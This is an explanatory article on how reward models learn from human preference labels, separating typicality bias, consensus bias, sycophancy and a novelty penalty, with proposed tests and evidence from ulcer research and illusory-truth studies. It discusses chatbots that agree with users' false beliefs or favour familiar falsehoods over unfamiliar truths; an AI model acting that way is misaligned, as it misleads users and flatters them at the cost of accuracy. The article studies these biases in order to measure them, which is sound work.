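# Novelty and consensus bias in reward models trained on human preferences

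## What are reward models, and which biases are in question?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives answers numerical scores that predict which ones people prefer. Older papers call it a "preference model". Chatbot developers use reward models to train language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time. Reward models are trained on human choices between pairs of answers, so a consistent bias among the people choosing can pass into the scores, and from there into the chatbot. The bias in question here is giving too little credit to claims that are correct but unfamiliar.

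Training starts from a base model, a language model that has so far learned only to continue text. Developers first show it examples of questions with good answers. They then need a way to mark answers as better or worse, and for many requests nobody can write down a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method of that name (RLHF), gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem can be marked correct, unlike an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" RLHF was developed around problems like the poems, but chatbots also answer factual questions, and raters compare two factual answers the same way they compare two poems, by choosing one over the other.

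### From a rater's choice to a score

In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Some projects collect several labels at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes labels from human annotators, from a carefully prompted language model, or from both.

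Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer's predicted chance is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%.

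The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. Developers fit it to the labels by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly its scores match the choices. Writing y⁺ for the answer the rater chose and y⁻ for the other, the loss on one label is:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is about 0.31 if the current scores put the chosen answer 1 point ahead, and about 1.31 if they put it 1 point behind. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

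The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If an answer to one question scores 3.2 and an answer to another scores 1.1, we therefore cannot conclude that the first answer is better. The meaningful quantity is the reward gap, which is the average reward of one kind of answer minus that of another kind for the same prompt.

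A preference label also doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. They may have chosen it because it was true, well written or flattering, and the loss is the same in each case. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) warns that a reward model can therefore reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgments without making clear what drives them. The labels usually come from more than one person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a single score that depends partly on how developers sampled and combined the comparisons, rather than a neutral "human preference".

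### How developers use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, the policy can drift into kinds of text that no rater ever compared, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π should maximise

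average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another (it is zero when they are identical). The weight β is the KL coefficient. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β means stronger optimisation. Some papers turn the symbol round. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, multiply the penalty by 1/β, so that a large β in their formulas means strong optimisation.

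This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and one of them scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.2, it does so about 148 times as often. A modest but consistent gap in reward can therefore lead the chatbot to give one kind of answer almost every time. Real training only approximates the best policy.

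Best-of-N sampling uses the reward without changing the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Optimisation becomes stronger as N grows, because the top score among more answers tends to be higher. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers then train the language model on the highest-scoring answers.

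Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs the same labels but no separate reward model. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy: it equals β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

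−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Every quantity in this formula except β is a probability under one of two language models, so developers can train the policy directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. The ratio of the policy's probabilities to the starting model's acts as an implicit reward. Any tendency in the raters' labels still enters the loss.

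A model judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, often in place of a reward model. A typical prompt, which Lambert reprints from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore the answers' order and length, and choose answer A, answer B or a tie. A model judge need not have had Bradley-Terry training, and its biases may come from its earlier training or the wording of the prompt. Evidence about model judges is therefore only indirect evidence about reward models.

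Reward models and LLM judges can be graded separately on predicting what people like and on identifying correct answers. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tests the first with 16,038 human preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. It tests the second with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that have verifiable correctness labels. A system could do well on the votes and badly on correctness if the voters shared a mistake.

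### The largest desert on Earth

Voters might well share a mistake about which desert is the largest on Earth. The largest is Antarctica, a polar desert of about 14.2 million square kilometres, since any place with very little precipitation is a desert, whatever its temperature. The familiar answer is the Sahara, which is the largest hot desert at about 9.2 million square kilometres. A good chatbot should recognise the common belief and still give the correct answer. Rafailov and colleagues similarly write that a model should know of a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it in half of its replies.

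Three different tendencies could make a reward model score a correct answer about Antarctica lower than it should.

*Typicality bias* is a preference for more predictable text when quality is equal. For example, "The largest desert on Earth is Antarctica, a polar desert" and "Antarctica, a polar desert, outsizes every other desert Earth has" make the same claim at about the same length, but the second wording is odder. A reward model has a typicality bias if it reliably scores the plainer version higher across many such pairs, even though that version is no clearer or more useful. Researchers measure typicality with a base model, which assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The logarithms of those probabilities sum to the text's log-likelihood, which is often averaged per token so that long answers do not count as unusual merely for being long. *Verbalized Sampling*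 (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models the reward as true usefulness plus a weight α times this log-likelihood, plus a noise term. Typicality bias corresponds to α above zero.

*Consensus bias* is a preference for the answer most people believe over a correct answer they don't believe, when the user has stated no view. A test for it can keep the wording fixed and change the claim, as in "The largest desert on Earth is the Sahara" and "The largest desert on Earth is Antarctica". A higher score for the Sahara could reflect consensus bias or a poor knowledge of geography. Adding the Gobi, which is also wrong but is not the popular mistake, helps separate these explanations. If a reward model scores Antarctica above the Gobi but below the Sahara, it is more likely to be following common belief than failing at geography in general.

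*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user when the answer should correct, qualify or resist what they said. To test for it, we can keep the two answers from the previous comparison, word for word, and end the prompt with "I think it's the Sahara." In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots in a similar way, adding "I think the answer is [incorrect answer], but I'm really not sure" to a question and comparing the result with that for the question alone. A reward model's raw scores on different prompts have no common zero, so we compare the gap between the two answers' scores on each prompt. Suppose Antarctica leads by 0.5 when the user states no view and trails by 0.7 when the user mentions the Sahara (invented figures). The user's opinion has then shifted the gap by 1.2.

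Sycophancy has looser meanings in the literature. Sharma and colleagues use the word for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues limit it to agreement with a false stance that the prompt states or implies, and they expressly exclude errors made when the prompt conveys no stance. Benchmarks vary too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses one that counts correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects, another that counts echoes of the user's opinions, and another that tests for excessive protection of the user's self-image. Only some of these involve a factual error.

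The *novelty penalty* is the reward a claim loses for being unfamiliar, with truth, supporting evidence and wording held fixed. Comparing the Sahara and Antarctica as answers to the original question cannot measure it, because one of them is false. Both are correct if the question is instead "Name a desert of more than nine million square kilometres." The answers "The Sahara, at about 9.2 million square kilometres" and "Antarctica, at about 14.2 million square kilometres" also have the same form and offer the same kind of support. If the Sahara still scores higher, and familiar answers do too across many questions of this type, the difference is an estimate of the novelty penalty.

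A reward model can penalize novelty and still rank the answers correctly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Antarctica answer in the original question gains 2 points for being true and loses 1.5 for being unfamiliar. It still wins by half a point, but the predicted preference for it falls from 88% to 62%. An accuracy test that only counted which answer came first would not detect this drop.

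### Why one bias is poor evidence for another

Suppose a rater sees the prompt with "I think it's the Sahara" in it and chooses a fluent answer naming the Sahara over a clumsy one naming Antarctica. All three biases predict that choice, and so does ignorance of the correct answer, so even thousands of such labels would not separate these explanations. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart. It helps to include a user who says "I think it's Antarctica", because sycophancy then favours the correct answer while consensus bias still favours the Sahara.

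Even careful designs leave some overlap. A base model has probably read many more sentences that call the Sahara the largest desert than sentences that call Antarctica the largest, so log-likelihood may reflect how popular a claim is as well as how plainly it is worded. A test of typicality should therefore keep the claim fixed, and a test of consensus bias should check how far the two answers differ in likelihood. The effect of the user's opinion also needs a control. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is likely one case of a more general failure, in which a model gives too much weight to information in its prompt. An experimenter could attribute the Sahara answer to a textbook instead of the user and see whether the gap between the two answers' scores changes as much.

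Writers on the subject do not always keep these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of familiar *text*, and their main test compares answers with equal correctness ratings, so it cannot show whether a popular falsehood beats an unfamiliar truth. Yet *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites their work for the statement that annotators prefer "familiar content", which a reader could easily take to include beliefs. That reading has some basis in the original paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, which lists among the psychological motives for typicality bias both the ease of reading fluent prose and the readiness to accept information that fits what one already thinks. The second motive concerns what a sentence claims, however it is worded.

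## When is it a mistake to mark down an unfamiliar claim?

The best reason to mark down unfamiliar claims is that most of them are wrong. A surprising statement in a chatbot's answer could be a real finding that the rater hasn't heard of, but it could also be a garbled fact, an invention or a crank theory. A rater with two minutes and no way to check is usually right to doubt it.

Good arguments don't necessarily change this. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blogger describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radical rewriting of ancient history. The book seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals and the rebuttals to those. Other cranks were about as persuasive, and their theories contradicted Velikovsky's and each other's, so most of the persuasive arguments had to be false. The blogger decided to trust professors of archaeology and ignore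 the arguments. A convincing argument isn't evidence for a claim if the arguments for false claims are just as convincing as those for true ones.

### What the evidence should do to the odds

Suppose that 10% of the unfamiliar claims a rater meets are true, so the odds that one is true are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Velikovsky's arguments had a ratio of about 1, so the probability stays at 10%. But suppose an answer gives evidence with a ratio of 20, such as a measurement from a source that rarely gets such things wrong. The odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to 20/29, or about 69%.

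*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* applies the same reasoning to experiments. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a study design that detects 80% of the true ones and gives a false alarm for 5% of the false ones yields 80 correct positive results and 45 mistaken ones. A positive result is then right 64% of the time. If the design detects only 30% of the true hypotheses, that figure falls to 40%. The base rate is 10% in both cases, but only the better design justifies believing a positive result.

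Suppose the rater must choose between the unfamiliar claim at 69% and a familiar one that contradicts it, and that exactly one of them is true. A rater who always picks the likelier answer would always choose the unfamiliar claim. One who picks in proportion to the probabilities would choose it 69% of the time. If raters choose it only 30% of the time, they are penalising it too heavily by either standard. They are behaving as if only about 2% of such claims were true, or as if the evidence were only about 4 times likelier when the claim is true, rather than 20 times. A reward model that learned their choices exactly would score the unfamiliar claim 0.85 points below the familiar one, whereas one that learned proportionate choices would score it 0.8 points above.

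This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed figures. With the same evidence and a base rate below about 4.8%, the familiar claim would still be the better bet. Real base rates are hard to find. The philosopher Paul Thagard studied how doctors came to accept that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and he writes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) that he knows of no non-arbitrary way to assign the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by assembling the claims themselves and telling raters what share is true, but they would still have to estimate how strong the evidence is.

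### Which doubts should a reward model copy?

The ulcer case shows that the same doubt can be sensible at one time and a mistake later. In January 1983 Barry Marshall, a young Australian doctor, submitted a report to a gastroenterology meeting proposing that a newly cultured stomach bacterium might cause ulcers. The organisers accepted 59 of 67 submissions and turned his down. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren had examined 100 patients and found the bacterium in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, but this was only a correlation. Most doctors thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. They also had a rival explanation, that acid caused ulcers, and treatments based on it seemed to work. Kimball Atwood notes on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine that drugs that neutralised or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo.

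Better evidence came from trials that removed the bacterium. In a trial Marshall and colleagues reported in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the infection and 21% of those who did not. Critics replied that bismuth, part of the treatment, might be healing the ulcers in some other way. An Austrian team then ran a trial without bismuth, and ulcers recurred in 85% of patients who took only an acid-suppressing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

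A gastroenterologist who doubted Marshall's claim in 1983 had a *justified prior* because, as Thagard argues, the claim conflicted with much of what doctors then had good reason to believe. A family doctor who doubted it in 1995 because they hadn't seen the trials showed *curable ignorance*. Someone who had read and understood the trials but still gave the claim its 1983 odds would have shown *a penalty that survives the evidence*. Such a penalty is hard to establish in any one person. In 1995, the critic John Graham was still objecting that nobody had produced an ulcer by transmitting the infection, a traditional requirement for proving that a microbe causes a disease. Thagard thinks that requirement is too strict, since curing a disease by removing the microbe is also strong evidence. They disagreed partly about how much the evidence should count, so a rater's excess penalty is easier to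 establish from many judgments than from one.

A reward model should treat these three doubts differently, even though preference labels do not distinguish them.

A reward model should copy a rater's justified suspicion of unfamiliar claims only where it has no better information. If it is built on a large language model, its training data may include relevant trials that the rater has not read, in which case the claim is unfamiliar only to the rater. The rater's base rate may also be the wrong one. People learn suspicion from salesmen, cranks and politicians, but the reward model's scores should depend on how often the particular chatbot's unfamiliar claims are true, which can change with every new version.

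Curable ignorance among raters causes errors in the labels. Developers can reduce it by giving raters more time, sources to consult or training in the subject. Otherwise, a reward model may make similar errors on claims that no rater saw. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) trained reward models to predict whether an answer was factually correct. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were false. The unfamiliar examples, which required knowledge the model lacked, were all correct in one version of the training data and all false in the other. As test questions became less familiar, the kind of error a model made depended on which version it was trained on. These models learned from correctness labels, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about human preferences, but it suggests how raters' blanket doubt could lead a reward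 model to give low scores by default to claims unfamiliar to it.

When people keep marking down an unfamiliar claim even after seeing good evidence for it, they are making an error that a reward model should not copy. Slate Star Codex concedes that even sensible caution has a drawback, because only people who never learned to distrust arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. A society can include both cautious and trusting people, but a reward model applies the same degree of caution to every answer it scores, and the chatbot that developers train on it brings that caution to all its users.

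### A test that separates truth from familiarity

A clean test needs four kinds of answer: true and familiar, true and unfamiliar, false and familiar, and false and unfamiliar. The question "Name a fruit that is a berry in the botanical sense" has answers of all four kinds. The blueberry is a familiar correct answer, and the banana is a correct answer that surprises many people. The strawberry is a familiar wrong answer, because botanists do not class it as a berry. The peach is an unfamiliar wrong answer, because few people would think of it as a berry. An experimenter can put each fruit into the same short sentence to keep length, confidence and style nearly constant, though some of the fruits' names may still be more typical than others.

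Research on reasoning provides a precedent for this crossing. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) used problems whose content agreed with everyday beliefs, violated them or was nonsense. Participants separately rated how believable the statements were, using versions they had not seen in the tasks. They rated statements that agreed with everyday beliefs as much more believable than those that violated them, and nonsense fell in between. A test of reward models should include ratings like these, since an experimenter's guess about what people find familiar may be wrong.

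Suppose a reward model gave these average scores across many questions of this type (the figures are made up):

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|
| **True** | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| **False** | 1.1 | −0.5 |

On average, the reward model prefers the truth in three of the four possible pairings of a truth with a falsehood. It scores familiar truths 0.9 above familiar falsehoods, unfamiliar truths 1.3 above unfamiliar falsehoods, and familiar truths 2.5 above unfamiliar falsehoods. But it scores unfamiliar truths below familiar falsehoods. If a benchmark used all four pairings equally often, and each comparison came out as the averages suggest, the reward model would be right 75% of the time.

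All of its failures would be in the remaining pairing, the unfamiliar truth against the familiar falsehood, where the truth scores 0.3 lower. Truth and familiarity favour opposite answers here, so the larger effect determines which answer scores higher. In the table, being true adds 1.1 points on average and being familiar adds 1.4, which accounts for the 0.3 gap. With a KL coefficient of 0.2 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the best policy would give the familiar falsehood about 4.5 times as often as the unfamiliar truth.

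In the top row, the drop from 2.0 to 0.8 estimates the novelty penalty. To test whether evidence reduces the penalty, the experimenter can add a passage from a botany textbook to each prompt and score the same two answers again. If the drop shrinks from 1.2 to 0.2, most of the penalty came from uncertainty that evidence can remove. If it stays near 1.2, the reward model gives the evidence too little weight or doesn't use it at all.

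The third factor is the user's stated view. Each comparison should run with no opinion in the prompt, with a user who suggests the familiar falsehood, and with a user who suggests the unfamiliar truth. Suppose the truth scores 0.3 below the falsehood in the neutral case, 1.0 below it when the user says "strawberry", and 0.4 above it when the user says "banana". Then the user's view shifts the gap by 0.7 in either direction, and the 0.3 deficit in the neutral case is a sign of consensus bias.

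Two further checks are necessary before blaming popularity. The first tests whether the reward model can recognise the true answer at all. The second uses questions where the popular answer is correct. Counterfactual answer pairs, which differ in a single feature, are useful for all of these comparisons.

### How many pairs does the test need?

The simplest result to report is a win rate, meaning the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar truth scores higher than the familiar falsehood. If the reward model had no tendency either way, the win rate would be 50%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% "power") while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a true win rate of p, the number of independent pairs they need is about

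n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This gives about 4,900 pairs to distinguish 52% from 50%, about 780 for 55%, and about 195 for 60%. The same numbers apply to deficits, so a test would need about 780 pairs to detect a win rate of 45%. A test with 100 pairs would often miss a modest bias, so finding none would be weak evidence that none exists.

Comparing two reward models takes more data. If their results were independent, distinguishing a win rate of 55% from one of 50% would take about 1,560 pairs per model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculator for this kind of problem. Its documentation cites earlier work that found standard test sets for language technology are too small to detect many of the effects that papers report.

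Researchers can get more from the same number of pairs by giving both reward models identical questions. Some questions are harder than others for both models, and comparing question by question removes much of that shared variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this wherever practicable and gives the formula

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation

where SE is the standard error of the difference, a measure of its uncertainty, and SE₁ and SE₂ are those of the two models' separate scores. If each model's score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the difference has one of about 5.7 points when the models' results are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 4 points.

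Related pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose an experimenter writes ten pairs about each of 78 misconceptions. If results for the same misconception have a correlation of 0.2, the 780 pairs carry about as much information as 280 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. Someone who tests 20 unbiased reward models at the 5% level should expect about one, so *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons made, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

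### The hindsight problem

A large sample will not help if the claims are already familiar. To build the test, experimenters need unfamiliar claims that they know to be true, and the obvious candidates are claims that experts once rejected and later accepted. But by the time everyone agrees that such a claim was right, a language model's training data usually includes many accounts of its vindication. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005, and "most stomach ulcers come from a bacterial infection" is now the textbook answer. We can't infer from a high score for that sentence how a reward model would have scored Marshall's report in 1983. The claim that bananas are berries may have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it often appears in trivia lists.

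Hindsight also distorts which claims experimenters choose for testing reward models. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, treated ulcer patients with a pill containing antibiotics from 1958 and claimed to have treated 30,000 people with nearly perfect results. The authorities refused his request for a trial of 100 patients, and a medical association fined him. He was probably right about the infection. Yet, as Atwood points out, he never saw or cultured the bacteria, and at the time his patients' testimonials would have looked much like a quack's. Early in the 20th century, some psychiatrists wrongly blamed insanity on bacteria and removed patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons. If a test contained only the theories that succeeded, a reward model that approved of every outlandish medical idea would get a perfect score. The test should also include failed theories that looked equally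 promising when they were new.

Researchers could avoid hindsight by using findings made after the model's training data ends. The model cannot know whether these findings are true, so a low score for the bare claim could be a justified prior, and the prompt must contain the evidence. The findings may also later prove wrong, because experts have had little time to check them. Cut-off dates are not fully reliable either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that reported and effective cut-offs differ even for modern language models. A result may also have circulated in drafts before publication.

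Another way is to train a model only on text from before a past date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve language models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024. Each was instruction-tuned on material based on documents from its own year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers similar models with public weights. Both projects were designed to make forecasts without accidental knowledge of the future, and none of the *DatedGPT* models has a cut-off early enough for the ulcer case. *A Language Model from 1913* describes Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, so all of them would predate Marshall's work.

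Old text can still contain modern additions. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which had been added when the books were scanned. A more serious problem is that someone would have to train reward models from these language models, and if today's raters supplied the preference labels, they would reintroduce hindsight. Small models may also be too weak to follow the evidence for a scientific claim, in which case a low score would reflect the model's incompetence.

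*Rare facts*, such as the birthplace of a minor official, are true but mentioned by few people or documents. They are easier to collect, but they usually don't contradict a popular false belief, so they can show a novelty penalty but not consensus bias. A reward model may also not know the fact, and unusual names make a sentence less predictable, which introduces typicality bias. Adding evidence doesn't completely solve these problems. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) tested whether information in a prompt sways language models more when it concerns unfamiliar people, places or things. The difference was not significant for every type of question, even in the larger models. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the same passage will have the same effect for a rare fact as for a well-known one, or apply one standard correction for the difference.

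*Misconceptions that experts have corrected* come with a familiar falsehood, which rare facts lack. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models, sets a clear standard for correct answers: a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so statements that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, count as false. But the benchmark also counts refusals as truthful because they assert nothing false, so experimenters should use only answers that make a definite claim. A more serious weakness is that experts and fact-checkers have usually published the correction widely, so a truth that is unfamiliar to the public may be very familiar to the reward model. A reward model that scores such a truth highly could still mark down one that is new to both the public and the model.

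## Why might human raters prefer what they already believe?

A rater who shares a popular mistake will usually mark it as correct. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites a survey in which 48% of teachers in Great Britain and 46% in the Netherlands believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. Suppose one of these teachers compares two chatbot answers, one that repeats the ten-percent figure and one that calls it a myth. The teacher will probably think the correct answer is wrong and choose the other. Shapira and colleagues call this *self-agreement*, because the rater favours the answer that matches their own belief. The rater doesn't have to want to flatter anyone, and may be trying hard to be accurate.

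When a rater prefers the response that says people use ten percent of their brains, that choice contributes to consensus bias if the user only asked how much of the brain people use, but it looks like sycophancy if the user had already suggested ten percent.

### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour an answer that agrees with a user's false view. The rater may share the view, or may not share it but find agreement more supportive or face-saving. Either reason would raise Shapira and colleagues' "mixed-pair bias statistic", which measures how strongly raters favour agreeing answers over correcting ones.

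If self-agreement explains much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Someone who writes a false belief into a prompt usually holds it, but an independent rater may not. The *author-coupling conjecture* is that labels from the people who wrote the prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than labels from other people.

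When the author of a prompt holds a false belief, it should matter less whether the author or an independent rater judges the answers if the belief is common. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters who hold the belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. The author would then choose that answer 80% of the time. An independent rater picked at random would choose it 26% of the time if 10% of raters hold the belief, and 74% of the time if 90% do.

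| Share of raters who hold the false belief | Author chooses the agreeing answer | Independent rater chooses it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 80% | 23% |
| 48% | 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |

On these assumptions, having different people write the questions and rate the answers would help a great deal with mistakes few people make, but very little with common ones. It would not help at all with a neutral question whose author is no more likely than anyone else to hold the false belief. So even if the conjecture is right, independent labelling would address one source of sycophancy but leave most consensus bias in place.

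Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, and no published test of it seems to exist. The closest comparison is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, who had a language model grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with users' claims. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where crowdworkers choose as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time.

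The datasets diverge more on false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This roughly matches the conjecture's prediction, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters. For example, Chatbot Arena contains more false claims than HH-RLHF and more users who seem hostile to disagreement.

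A proper test would ask the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers what they believe, then give both groups the same prompts and answers to judge. The test needs to ask about beliefs because a stranger who rejects the user's view but still chooses the answer that agrees with it can't be favoring their own beliefs.

### Why familiar claims seem true

Familiarity can also sway people who have no prior belief about a claim. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers' faces, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. This *mere exposure effect* concerns liking, and because none of the items was a claim, the experiments don't show whether people are more likely to believe familiar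 claims.

The *illusory truth effect* is the tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it repeated. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the original 1977 experiment, in which Hasher and colleagues had college students rate 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in more than one session and others appeared only once. Few students could have checked the statements from memory. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes a false one, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Students rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether they were true or false.

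This design comes closer than any other in human psychology to measuring the novelty penalty. The experimenter decides which statements to repeat, and can swap the two sets for half of the participants, so that repeated and new statements differ only in familiarity. But "new" means only that the participant hasn't seen the statement in the laboratory. A claim that contradicts something the participant has heard since childhood is unfamiliar in a much stronger sense, and these experiments don't measure how large the penalty is for such a claim.

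The effect is small but reliable. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small-study effects, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The correction was necessary because suspiciously few small studies had null or negative results. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. Effect sizes also varied widely between studies, so 0.37 is a poor guide to the effect in any particular setting.

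The usual explanation is *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. A repeated statement is easier to read, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Other sources of ease have a similar effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that people judge a claim more likely to be true when it appears in an easier-to-read colour contrast. A competing explanation, which Ye and colleagues call the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the connections between the ideas in a statement, and people judge a statement true when its ideas fit together in their memory. Both explanations could be partly right.

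The two theories suggest different biases in preference labels. Fluency depends heavily on wording, so it could give raters a typicality bias. Connections in memory depend on the claim, so they could make a rater favour "we use ten percent of our brains" however oddly an answer phrased it, which is closer to consensus bias. Most experiments repeat statements word for word, which makes both the wording and the claim more familiar, so we can't use them to determine which bias to expect in raters.

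Most of these experiments also don't check whether repetition affects judgments of truth in particular. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that repetition might make the same statements seem more likeable or important too, in which case some supposed illusory truth would be ordinary mere exposure. A preference label doesn't separate the two, since raters can choose an answer because they like it or because they believe it. The difference matters more for remedies, because a reliable source might correct a mistaken belief without making the correct answer any more appealing.

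### Does knowing better help?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, reports two experiments in which repeating a statement made participants rate it as more true, even when it contradicted facts they could produce when tested. Psychologists had long assumed that this illusory truth effect only worked on people who didn't know the answer. One of the statements, quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, was "A sari is the name of the short plaid skirt worn by Scots". Reading it once made participants rate it as more true later. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency, or how easy a statement is to process, without consulting their own knowledge.

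Participants who gave higher ratings may only have moved from "definitely false" to "probably false", without coming to believe that saris were Scottish. The finding matters for preference labels because a rater who knows that the ten-percent figure is a myth might still penalise it too little, and choose an answer that contains it if the answer is better in other ways.

Strong opinions do not seem to protect people from the effect of repetition either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repetition made such claims seem truer even to people who endorsed climate science. But according to Ye and colleagues, repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. In one line of research, telling people that a fact-checker disputed a claim had little impact on the effect, but labelling the claim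 "false" eliminated it.

*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* shows that paying attention to accuracy can also remove the effect. Developers can instruct raters to prioritize accuracy, but much of the evidence that this helps concerns the moment when people first meet a claim, and Ye and colleagues recommend prompting them to evaluate it then. Most raters first heard the myth that we use ten percent of our brains years before they rated anything, perhaps from an advertisement or a teacher, so an instruction to be accurate may come too late to undo the effect of that earlier exposure.

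### Do experts welcome new ideas?

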